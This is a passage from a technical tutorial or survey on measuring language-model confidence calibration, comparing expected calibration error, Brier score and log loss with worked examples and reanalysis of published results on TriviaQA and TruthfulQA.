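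On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.138 for the original Llama2-7B, 0.105 with their method and 0.103 when they add temperature scaling. If the original model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE has a standard error of about 0.02 on 420 questions, which gives an interval from roughly 0.10 to 0.18. The methods score the same answers, so some of this noise cancels in a comparison, and the improvement from 0.138 to 0.105 may well be real. The difference between 0.105 and 0.103 is too small to rank the two methods, as is the difference on TriviaQA, where temperature scaling alone scored 0.079 and Liu and colleagues' method 0.081.

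### Absolute and squared gaps

The formula also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues average absolute gaps, as above. Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average "(squared) error" between accuracy and confidence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) square the gaps, average them over 20 bins of equal width, take the square root and call the result root-mean-square calibration error. With the same five bins, the ten answers score 0.14 with absolute gaps, 0.03 with squared gaps and 0.19 with the root of the average squared gap. The root version is never lower than the absolute one and gives more weight to large gaps.

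Tian and colleagues describe ECE as using squared gaps, but their results look as if they were calculated with absolute gaps. For one method on science questions, they report 0.309 for both ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling. With squared gaps, the two could be equal only if the answers in each bin were all correct or all incorrect. It is much more plausible that the gaps were absolute and the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 1, since both scores would then equal its error rate.

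### A constant confidence has zero ECE

The most serious weakness of ECE remains even with unlimited data. Suppose a model has base accuracy $a$ and gives every answer the confidence $a$. All $N$ answers then fall into one bin, whose mean confidence is $a$ and whose accuracy is also $a$. Therefore

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{N}{N}\,|a - a| = 0.$$

Giving all ten answers a constant 0.50 would therefore improve ECE from 0.14 to zero while removing all information about which of them are wrong. (With equal-count bins, the constant could score slightly above zero, because the program would have to split the tied answers into several bins.)

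A model would normally need information about its base accuracy to do this, but not on the binary version of TruthfulQA. There it could pick at random between the two options, report a confidence of 0.50 every time, and have an expected accuracy equal to its confidence.

Training can also lower ECE without improving how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve on mathematics problems like those in the training data. They conclude that the model moved its answers among a few common confidence values until average confidence was about right, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC did rise on TriviaQA, so the same training can affect ranking differently on different questions.

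ECE also doesn't test whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another. For example, a model can answer "Where was the director of *A Bronx Tale* born?" by identifying the director and then recalling his birthplace. If the question instead gives the director's name, it should be no harder, so a coherent model would be at least as confident in its answer.

Matta and colleagues tested this on two-step questions with a Qwen model, measuring confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed in meaning. The model was more confident in the full question than in the easier remainder in 31 percent of cases. Some of these violations may be noise, because an agreement rate from 16 samples can easily be off by 0.1. Stated confidence had violations in only 4.9 percent of cases, mainly because it was close to 1 for almost every question. The agreement rate was still the best calibrated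 of the three measures they compared on SimpleQA, with a root-mean-square error of 0.251, compared with 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for the probability of "True".

### Gaps that cancel within a bin

Calibration depends on the set of questions as well as on the model. Matta and colleagues point out that a model with zero calibration error on a whole benchmark can still have a large error on part of it, such as the questions it gets wrong. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals the mean confidence, which is 0.53 for the five wrong answers in the example. This test is harsh because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Testing by topic is fairer because a user can see what a question is about.

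Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.70 to 100 answers about film and 100 about sport. It gets 90 of the film answers and 50 of the sport answers right. All 200 answers fall in the same bin, where the accuracy is 140/200 = 0.70, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is zero. But the model is 20 points underconfident about film and 20 points overconfident about sport. No choice of bins can reveal this, because every answer has the same confidence.

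Knowing which groups to check is difficult. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) look for miscalibrated groups automatically. They compute the error on each input as the label minus the confidence, which is positive when the model was underconfident and negative when it was overconfident. They train a small network to place inputs with similar errors near each other, then average the errors of neighbouring inputs. A penalty stops the network from isolating every input, because the averages would then only reproduce the noise in single labels.

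The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters. The true log-odds of a right answer were 1 higher than the model's in one cluster and 1 lower in another. At a confidence of 0.50, the true chance of a right answer was therefore about 0.73 in the first of these and 0.27 in the second. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method recovered the hidden errors with a correlation of 0.95.

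Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 language models on four datasets, for a total of 48 combinations. Three datasets were multiple-choice tests, and in the fourth the models predicted which of two replies a person preferred. For each combination, the method marked regions where it estimated the model to be more than 5 points overconfident or underconfident. In 18 of the 48 combinations, smooth ECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two regions than over the whole test set. That region contained 41 percent of the test examples on average.

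These were not rare cases, at least in the 18 combinations where the problem was largest. The method learned the regions from training data and measured the errors on separate test data, so the errors are unlikely to be only noise. The results varied a lot, and some models were overconfident by a similar amount almost everywhere. The study doesn't include TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and it tested only base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into an assistant.

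Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested whether ordinary recalibration solves the problem. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression lowered smooth ECE over the whole test set, but they often raised it in regions where the model had been well calibrated. Both methods make the same adjustment whenever two answers have the same confidence, so they can't raise confidence in the film answers while lowering it in the sport answers.

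### Calibration within groups on TriviaQA

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason step by step and answer questions from four benchmarks, including TriviaQA. They used the probability of "True" as the confidence. The TriviaQA test set had 2,938 questions, and accuracy was 62 percent, measured by exact match with the accepted names.

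They grouped the answers by topic and by features of the reasoning traces. A clustering program sorted the TriviaQA questions into 27 overlapping topics. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read each trace without seeing the reference answer and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the answering model had expressed uncertainty or seriously considered several answers.

They then applied multicalibration, the method Valentin and colleagues also used. It looks for the combination of group and confidence level where a correction would reduce the squared error most. It replaces the confidence there with the accuracy observed on separate calibration data, and repeats this until every group has a small error. These are the results on TriviaQA, where the calibration errors within topics are averages of squared gaps:

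| Correction | Average over topics | Worst topic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.328 | 0.294 |
| One map for all answers | 0.022 | 0.084 | 0.209 |
| By topic | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.185 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.017 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| By both | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.163 |

The second row, the important one for ECE, uses a single map that sets each confidence to the accuracy of its bin, so the model should look well calibrated over all questions. But the worst topic still has an average squared gap of 0.084, or a typical gap of about 29 points. On PopQA, the worst topic's value was 0.436, or about 66 points.

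These values are also noisy. With 2,938 questions, 27 topics and ten bins per topic, many bins have only 10 or 20 answers, so chance alone could add about 0.01 to the average over topics. Much of the 0.014 that remains after correction by topic may therefore be noise. The value for the worst topic is even less certain, because it is the largest of 27 noisy values. It is 0.046 after correcting by topic and 0.066 after correcting by both kinds of group, but Fedorova and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 0.02 for each, so the table can't show which correction is better for that topic.

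Checking calibration by topic can also miss errors within a topic. Fedorova and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Among computer-security answers with confidences between 0.70 and 0.80 after correction by topic, mean confidence was 76.1 percent and accuracy was 74.7 percent, a gap of 1.4 points. But accuracy was 50.0 percent when the reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6 percent for the other 53 answers. Mean confidence was about 76 percent in both groups.

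These percentages imply that the first group had 34 answers, so the average gap was about 19 points once the groups were separated. Fedorova and colleagues probably chose this example because it was striking, and such small groups can exaggerate the difference. Still, if the true accuracy were 76 percent, a group of 34 answers would very rarely include only 17 correct ones.

### What ECE tells a user

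If a model has an ECE near zero on a large test set, its confidence on similar questions should, on average, roughly match how often it is right. But a low ECE doesn't make any particular answer trustworthy. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 500 answers at 0.90 confidence will get about 50 of them wrong. If hallucinations are confident errors, those 50 are hallucinations, and they have the same confidence as the 450 or so right answers.

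A model can also have a low ECE but be poorly calibrated at the confidence levels that matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.90 and only half of them are right. The gap between their confidence and accuracy is 0.40, but they add only 0.02 to ECE. Someone worried about confident errors should look at the highest bins of the reliability diagram and at how many answers they contain. In the ten-answer example, the top bin has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of only 0.67.

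ECE also varies greatly with the kind of question. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence in its answers. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.024, which is barely distinguishable from perfect calibration with 1,000 questions. With the same prompt, its ECE was 0.350 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A user who had learned to trust the model's stated confidence on trivia questions would have been badly misled on these.

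Developers rarely publish figures that users could use to spot this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked recent technical reports and model cards from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They mention the GPT-4 technical report as an earlier exception.

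## The Brier score

ECE averages over groups of answers, so errors within a group can cancel. The Brier score instead compares each confidence with the label of its own answer:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

It is 0 if every right answer has a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer a confidence of 0, and 1 in the opposite case. It needs no bins, so it avoids both the arbitrary choice of bins and the upward bias that ECE has on small test sets. The ten-answer example gives these squared errors:

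| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.7225 | 0.0625 | 0.0900 | 0.4225 | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.1225 | 0.0625 |

The squared errors add up to 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.210. About a third of the total comes from answer 3, the confident error. The score penalises too little confidence as well as too much, so answer 8, which is right at a confidence of 0.45, adds as much to the total as answer 7, which is wrong at 0.55.

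Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could sometimes get a better score by reporting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that incentive. His example also had ten forecasts of the probability of rain. He added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. The ten answers would score 0.42 in his version.

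### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose an answer has a probability $\pi$ of being right and the model gives it the confidence $p$. The expected squared error is

$$\pi(1-p)^2 + (1-\pi)p^2 = p^2 - 2\pi p + \pi = (p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The term before it is zero when $p = \pi$ and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the only confidence that minimises the expected score. A score with this property is *strictly proper*.

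Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson compare the Brier score with one that averages absolute errors. If an answer is right with probability 0.70, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a confidence of 0.70 but only 0.30 for a confidence of 1. Training or selecting a model on absolute error would therefore favor exaggerated confidence. Squared error reverses the order, with an expected value of 0.21 for a confidence of 0.70 and 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

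This guarantee covers the confidence but not the choice of answer. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect the rain, a language model produces the answers that its confidence is scored on. If it gave an absurd answer to every question with a confidence of 0, its Brier score would be 0, the best possible. The RLCR training reward avoids this by adding a point for each right answer.

### Murphy's decomposition

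Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) that the Brier score has three parts. The algebra above gives a short derivation. Put all answers with the same confidence in one group, and let group $k$ have $n_k$ answers, confidence $P_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. Replacing $\pi$ with $a_k$ in the formula above shows that the group's mean squared error is

$$(P_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

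The average of $a_k(1-a_k)$ over all answers equals $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is base accuracy, minus the variance of the group accuracies. The whole score is therefore

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Reliability* is a calibration error, much like ECE with squared gaps. The name is confusing because a lower value is better. It is large when a model often gives high confidence to wrong answers or low confidence to right ones.

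*Resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. If accuracy is the same at every level, so that answers at 0.90 are right only as often as answers at 0.40, resolution is zero and nobody can use the confidence to pick out hallucinations. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score.

*Uncertainty* depends only on base accuracy. It is highest when half of the answers are right and is the same at 20 percent accuracy as at 80 percent, so it is not a hallucination rate.

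The five bins used for ECE give these contributions for the ten answers:

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.0163 | 0.0083 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.0500 |
| Total | | | 0.0347 | 0.0667 |

More than half of the reliability term comes from answers 9 and 10, which are wrong but have confidences of only 0.35 and 0.25. Few people would call them hallucinations. The same two answers provide three quarters of the resolution, because the model correctly marks them as doubtful. Someone interested in confident errors therefore needs the rows of this table as well as the totals.

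With an uncertainty of 0.25, the three parts give 0.0347 − 0.0667 + 0.25 = 0.218, which is 0.008 more than the actual score. The formula is exact only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derive the correction for bins with differing confidences in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. It adds the variance of the confidences within bins and subtracts twice their covariance with the labels. In the example these terms are 0.002 and 0.010, so the correction is −0.008.

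The covariance term reflects ranking within bins. In the top bin, for instance, the two right answers have higher confidence than the wrong one, and the three-part formula leaves this out because it uses only the bin's averages. Coarser bins lose more of this information, and with a single bin the three parts of the example add up to 0.270. In seasonal forecasts of sea temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the sum exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25 percent when there were few bins.

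Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to calculate the parts. It recalibrates the answers by replacing each confidence with its group's accuracy. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Uncertainty is the score of a constant confidence equal to base accuracy, and resolution is uncertainty minus the recalibrated score. With the five bins, the recalibrated score of the ten answers is 0.183, so reliability is 0.210 − 0.183 = 0.027. This method includes the −0.008 in reliability, whereas Stephenson and colleagues prefer to include it in resolution, which raises resolution to 0.075. Papers can therefore report different values for the parts from the same answers and bins.

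This recalibration makes the score look too good, as isotonic regression does when it is fitted to the test answers. With one answer per bin, the recalibrated score would be zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that this bias occurs in general. Recalibration on separate data can still remove much of the reliability term. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Improving resolution requires better information about which of the model's answers are wrong.

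### A model that knows less can score better

If a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its base accuracy $a$, reliability and resolution are both zero and the Brier score is $a(1-a)$. This is 0.25 at a base accuracy of 0.50 and 0.16 at 0.20. A model that gets a fifth of the questions right and always gives a confidence of 0.20 therefore has a better score than the 0.210 in the ten-answer example, although its confidences don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It scores well because most of its answers are wrong and it gives all of them low confidence.

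This makes Brier scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested their own method and 19 others on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TRACE records how uncertain the model was at each token and preserves sharp peaks, which an average over the whole answer would dilute. Its extended version, TRACE+, converts such features into a probability with logistic regression. These are the results for TRACE+, with the range over the 19 other methods:

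| | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, TRACE+ | 0.160 | 0.091 |
| Brier score, other methods | 0.176 to 0.219 | 0.093 to 0.094 |
| AUROC, TRACE+ | 0.847 | 0.654 |

The confidences are much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, as measured by AUROC, even though their Brier scores are much better there. Only 86 of the 817 TruthfulQA answers counted as correct, so a constant confidence of 0.105 would have a Brier score of 0.094, and none of the methods does much better.

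The grader probably contributed to this. Cheng and colleagues' judge rated models of similar size truthful on 66 to 86 percent of the TruthfulQA questions. At an accuracy of 66 percent, the constant would score 0.224 instead of 0.094. So changing the definition of a correct answer can change the Brier score far more than changing the confidence method.

### The Brier skill score

The *Brier skill score* corrects for base accuracy by comparing the score with that of the constant:

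$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{B}{a(1-a)}.$$

The skill score is 1 for perfect confidences, 0 for the constant and negative for anything worse than the constant. The ten answers have a skill score of 1 − 0.210/0.25 = 0.16, so their squared error is 16 percent lower than the constant's. TRACE+ has a skill score of only about 0.03 on TruthfulQA and probably between 0.27 and 0.36 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA figure is a range because Xu and colleagues don't give the base accuracy for that test. The constant's Brier score there can't be above 0.25, and it should be at least 0.219, since even the worst of the other methods had an AUROC of 0.70 and so contained useful information.

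The decomposition implies that the skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. The score is therefore negative when the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is larger than resolution, and this can happen even when the confidences are informative. If half of the answers are right, a constant confidence of 0.50 has a skill score of 0 and a constant confidence of 0.90 has a skill score of −0.64, although neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

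Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over individual forecasts can give all constant forecasts the same expected value. Under a proper score, the best constant forecast must be the true base rate, so other constants score worse. They advise requiring a forecasting system to beat the best forecast that uses no skill.

They also note that the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample if $a$ comes from the same answers being scored. This should matter little with hundreds of questions, but very high or very low base accuracy is a bigger problem. At 99 percent accuracy, a constant forecast of $a$ has a Brier score of 0.0099, so a few grading mistakes can determine the sign of the skill score.

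### Objections and replies

The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, so a change in the score doesn't show which of them changed. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.70 and gets 70 percent of them right, and gives the other half 0.30 and gets 30 percent right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.21, the same as in the ten-answer example, and its AUROC is 0.70, lower than the example's 0.80. The decomposition, or at least ECE and AUROC, should therefore be reported with the Brier score. An advantage of combining the two properties is that a model can't get a good Brier score by giving up its ranking, as it can with ECE. In the ten-answer example, giving every answer a confidence of 0.50 results in zero ECE but raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25.

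Another objection is that squared error is too lenient on extreme confidence. *Log loss*, the usual alternative, charges $-\log p$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, but it penalises a confident error much more:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

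Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.999 triples the log loss but raises the squared error by less than a quarter. If answer 3 had a confidence of 0.999, the Brier score of the ten answers would be 0.238, still better than the 0.25 obtained by giving every answer a confidence of 0.50. Their log loss would rise from 0.61 to 1.11, far worse than the 0.69 obtained with the same constant confidence. Anyone who considers near-certain errors especially dangerous has good reason to prefer log loss.

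Log loss has the drawback of being infinite if a wrong answer has a confidence of exactly 1. Confidence based on agreement among samples is often exactly 1, and some models state 100 percent. A program then has to cap the confidence, and the choice of cap can decide the result, since a wrong answer adds 6.9 to the total loss with a cap of 0.999 and 13.8 with a cap of 0.999999. The answer graded as wrong may even be right, if the grader missed an alias. By contrast, one bad label can change the Brier score by at most $1/N$. This makes the Brier score safer for automatically graded answers, though an evaluator should count the errors at very high confidence separately. Log loss can also be split into reliability and resolution parts, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows for proper scores in general.

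The Brier score also gives equal weight to every decision threshold. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, a system with threshold $\tau$ misses $1-\tau$ points when it withholds a right answer and loses $\tau$ when it gives a wrong one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the cost is

$$\int_p^1 (1-\tau)\,d\tau = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \quad\text{for a right answer,}\qquad \int_0^p \tau\,d\tau = \frac{p^2}{2} \quad\text{for a wrong one.}$$

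This equals half the squared error. But a real system has one threshold, so the average can mislead its operator. At $\tau = 0.80$, the ten-answer model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 and scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4 points. A model with a constant confidence of 0.50 has a worse Brier score but would do better at this threshold, because it would abstain every time and score zero.

An operator who knows the threshold should calculate the points at that threshold directly. Equal weights are more defensible for a benchmark, whose users may need very different thresholds. If only some thresholds are plausible, an evaluator can give them more weight in the integrals, and the result is still a proper score. Log loss, for example, uses weights of $1/(\tau(1-\tau))$, which are very large near 0 and 1, so it penalizes extreme confidence heavily.

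### Scores reported only after calibration

Many papers calculate the Brier score only after post-hoc calibration. This is reasonable when they compare methods, because some confidence scores aren't probabilities until calibration converts them. Calibration also removes most of the reliability term, so the remaining score mainly reflects how much information each method provides about correctness. But the result describes the model together with its calibration map, not the confidence that a user of the original model would see.

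Tian and colleagues report the Brier score only after temperature scaling. In one of their tests on TruthfulQA, Claude 1 gave two guesses with a probability for each, and they scored the more probable guess. The Brier score of 0.197 looks respectable, but the ECE before scaling was 0.450.

The decomposition gives a rough estimate of the missing Brier score from before temperature scaling. Answers with equal confidence before scaling still have equal confidence afterwards, so resolution and uncertainty stay almost the same. The average gap of 0.450 before scaling implies a reliability term of at least 0.450² = 0.20, while the ECE of 0.085 afterwards implies a term of perhaps 0.01 or 0.02. The original Brier score was therefore probably close to 0.4, about twice the reported one.

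Valentin and colleagues report both versions for TriviaQA answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Several of their methods have an accuracy of 0.689, which matches what a detector would get by accepting every answer. This implies a base accuracy of 0.689 and a score of 0.214 for the constant, from which the skill scores below follow:

| Confidence | Brier, raw | Brier, calibrated | Skill, raw | Skill, calibrated |
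|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer doesn't contradict itself | 0.644 | 0.213 | −2.00 | 0.01 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.536 | 0.203 | −1.50 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.247 | 0.182 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Consistency with ten other samples | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

In the first method, the model is asked only whether the text of the answer is free of contradictions. Calibration improves this method's Brier score by 0.43, the largest gain in the table, but the calibrated score is still no better than that of a constant confidence. The calibrated scores alone show that the method is uninformative, but not that its raw confidences are much worse than a constant. They also don't show that the consistency score has the advantage of hardly needing calibration.

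The fitting data also matter. Valentin and colleagues fitted the calibration on 80 percent of their questions, about 14,000 graded answers from the same benchmark. Someone deploying the model may have no such set and may have to fit the calibration on other questions.

Xu and colleagues tested this by fitting TRACE+ on three tasks and applying it to the fourth. On TruthfulQA, AUROC was 0.659, about the same as with calibration on TruthfulQA itself, but the Brier score rose from 0.091 to 0.212, more than twice the constant's 0.094. Xu and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in base accuracy between the tasks, which make the fitted probabilities wrong even when the ranking is preserved. On TriviaQA, fitting on the other tasks raised the Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.169.

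## Why the three metrics disagree on the same answers

To see how the metrics can disagree, keep the labels of the ten-answer example and change only the confidences. The same five answers are right in every row of this table, and ECE uses the same five equal-width bins as before:

| Confidences | acc@50 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| All halved | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
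| 0.50 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.445 | 0.405 |

The last row has the best acc@50, the constant confidence has the best ECE, and the original confidences have the best Brier score. With a constant confidence, all ten answers tie, so the acc@50 shown for it is the expected value under random tie-breaking.

Halving every confidence keeps the answers in the same order, so acc@50 stays at 0.80. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that this holds for any strictly increasing transformation. But mean confidence falls to 0.32 while half of the answers are still right, so the model goes from overconfident to underconfident and ECE rises. The Brier score rises by only 0.03, because the total squared error falls from 1.63 to 0.41 on the wrong answers and rises from 0.47 to 1.99 on the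 right ones. No wrong answer now has a confidence above 0.43, so none counts as a hallucination under the confidence-based definition, although the model still gives the same five wrong answers.

The constant confidence has zero ECE but can't rank the answers. The original confidences have a better Brier score because they separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to make up for their worse calibration.

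In the last row, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the top half contains no errors. Yet the model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to all five wrong answers. All ten answers fall into one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.945 and an accuracy of 0.50. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 0.81, and together the five account for nearly all of the Brier score. Someone could use the confidences to pick out every wrong answer, but only if they already knew that 0.90 means "wrong" here.

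### What recalibration can repair

Bad calibration is usually easier to repair than bad ranking. Doubling the halved confidences restores the original ones. Platt scaling can move 0.99 close to 1 and 0.90 close to 0, which would bring the Brier score of the last row close to zero. No map can improve the ranking of the constant confidences, because it gives all ten answers the same new value.

Isotonic regression, fitted to these same ten labels, would give the four rows Brier scores of 0.13, 0.13, 0.25 and 0. These scores are too low because the same labels are used for fitting and testing, but their order is informative because it now matches acc@50. Temperature scaling, by contrast, can lower the last row's Brier score only to about 0.22, at a temperature of about 6, because it can't move a confidence of 0.90 below 0.50.

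*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes a case of good calibration with poor ranking. Rescaling confidence with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error for two models in both languages. Filtering by confidence then worked well for Qwen on the English questions but poorly for Jais, whose confidence partly reflected a preference for certain option letters. The paper recommends reporting AUROC or a risk-coverage curve alongside calibration error, because a rescaled model can have a small ECE just by being uncertain about everything.

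### LitCab on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

Liu and colleagues compared several confidence methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023 that is weak by current standards. They used 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA and 420 from TruthfulQA. GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. The model's original confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

Their own method, LitCab, trains one linear layer on the model's last-layer activations $h$. The layer adds a correction to the logits,

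$$\text{new logits} = \text{logits} + Wh + b,$$

and the corrected token probabilities give a new geometric mean. The model still writes its answers with the original logits, so only the confidences change. For training, Liu and colleagues took the reference answer $y$ to each question and three wrong answers $y'$ sampled from the model, and minimised the sum over the wrong answers of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + p(y') - p(y)\big),$$

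where $p$ is the new confidence.

Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the expression can't be negative and the maximum has no effect. The loss is therefore $1-p(y)+p(y')$, the sum of the absolute errors on the right and wrong answers. Jolliffe and Stephenson's comparison showed that absolute error favours exaggerated confidence, so minimising this loss doesn't by itself lead the layer to the true probability. If LitCab improves calibration, its small capacity and early stopping are probably part of the reason.

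The comparison also includes temperature scaling of the logits, label smoothing (retraining the model towards slightly less certain predictions), stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and P(IK), a linear layer that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. These are the TriviaQA results:

| Method | acc@50 | cov@60 | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.203 |
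| Temperature scaling | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.195 |
| Label smoothing | 0.302 | 0.019 | 0.184 | 0.259 |
| P(IK) | 0.372 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.277 |
| Stated confidence | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.431 | 0.409 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.181 | 0.253 |
| LitCab | 0.478 | 0.201 | 0.081 | 0.203 |
| LitCab and temperature | 0.478 | 0.201 | 0.079 | 0.199 |

And these are the TruthfulQA results, with a lower accuracy target for coverage:

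| Method | acc@50 | cov@40 | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.314 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.314 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| Label smoothing | 0.181 | 0.000 | 0.134 | 0.175 |
| P(IK) | 0.267 | 0.005 | 0.323 | 0.349 |
| Stated confidence | 0.233 | 0.224 | 0.510 | 0.474 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.405 | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.194 |
| LitCab | 0.314 | 0.195 | 0.105 | 0.206 |
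| LitCab and temperature | 0.314 | 0.195 | 0.103 | 0.203 |

Temperature scaling leaves acc@50 unchanged on both benchmarks, as the halving did in the ten-answer example. It improves ECE and the Brier score on TriviaQA but worsens both on TruthfulQA. This may be because Liu and colleagues appear to have fitted the temperature to the text of the reference answers rather than to correctness labels. A temperature that improves predictions of a full TruthfulQA sentence's wording can still make the geometric mean a worse estimate of whether the sentence is true.

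LitCab lowers ECE on TriviaQA from 0.112 to 0.081, about as much as temperature scaling does, but its Brier score stays at 0.203. Murphy's decomposition suggests that worse resolution offset the gain in reliability. The uncertainty term is unchanged because the answers are the same. The reliability term is at least the square of ECE, so its lower bound falls from 0.0125 to 0.0066. If reliability itself improved by about 0.006, resolution must have got worse by about as much to leave the Brier score unchanged. The drop in acc@50 from 0.500 to 0.478 also suggests worse resolution.

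But LitCab nearly doubles cov@60. Of its 201 most confident answers, 121 are right, just over 60 percent. That leaves 118 right answers among the next 299, or 39 percent. The original model reaches just over 60 percent with 111 answers, and about 47 percent of its next 389 are right. So LitCab seems to do better at the very top of the ranking and worse in the middle, and each of the two selective metrics reflects only one of these changes.

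Label smoothing on TruthfulQA has the best Brier score in the table and the worst acc@50. Unlike LitCab, label smoothing changes the model and therefore its answers. Liu and colleagues retrained Llama2-7B for ten epochs on fewer than 400 questions and suspect that it overfitted. If the retrained model's confidence ranks its answers no worse than chance, its base accuracy is at most its acc@50 of 0.181. Giving every answer a confidence equal to that base accuracy would then produce a Brier score of at most 0.148. Label smoothing's score of 0.175 is worse than that, and looks good mainly because the model gets so few questions right.

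On the same check, the original model appears to do slightly worse than the constant. If its ranking is no worse than chance, its base accuracy on TruthfulQA is at most 0.314. A constant confidence equal to its base accuracy would then have a Brier score of 0.215 or less, compared with the model's 0.218, where lower is better.

Among the methods that did not change the model, agreement among samples does best on all three metrics on TruthfulQA, but on TriviaQA it does worse than the original confidence on all three. The metrics often agree when the differences between methods are large and the answers stay the same.

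### Which of these differences exceed sampling error

If a method keeps the answers and moves every confidence by $\delta$, label noise gives the change in the Brier score a standard error of at most $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. Liu and colleagues don't report how far the confidences moved, but even a shift of 0.10 would give a standard error of at most 0.003 on TriviaQA and 0.005 on TruthfulQA. Temperature scaling changed the Brier score by −0.008 on TriviaQA and +0.022 on TruthfulQA, so both changes are probably real.

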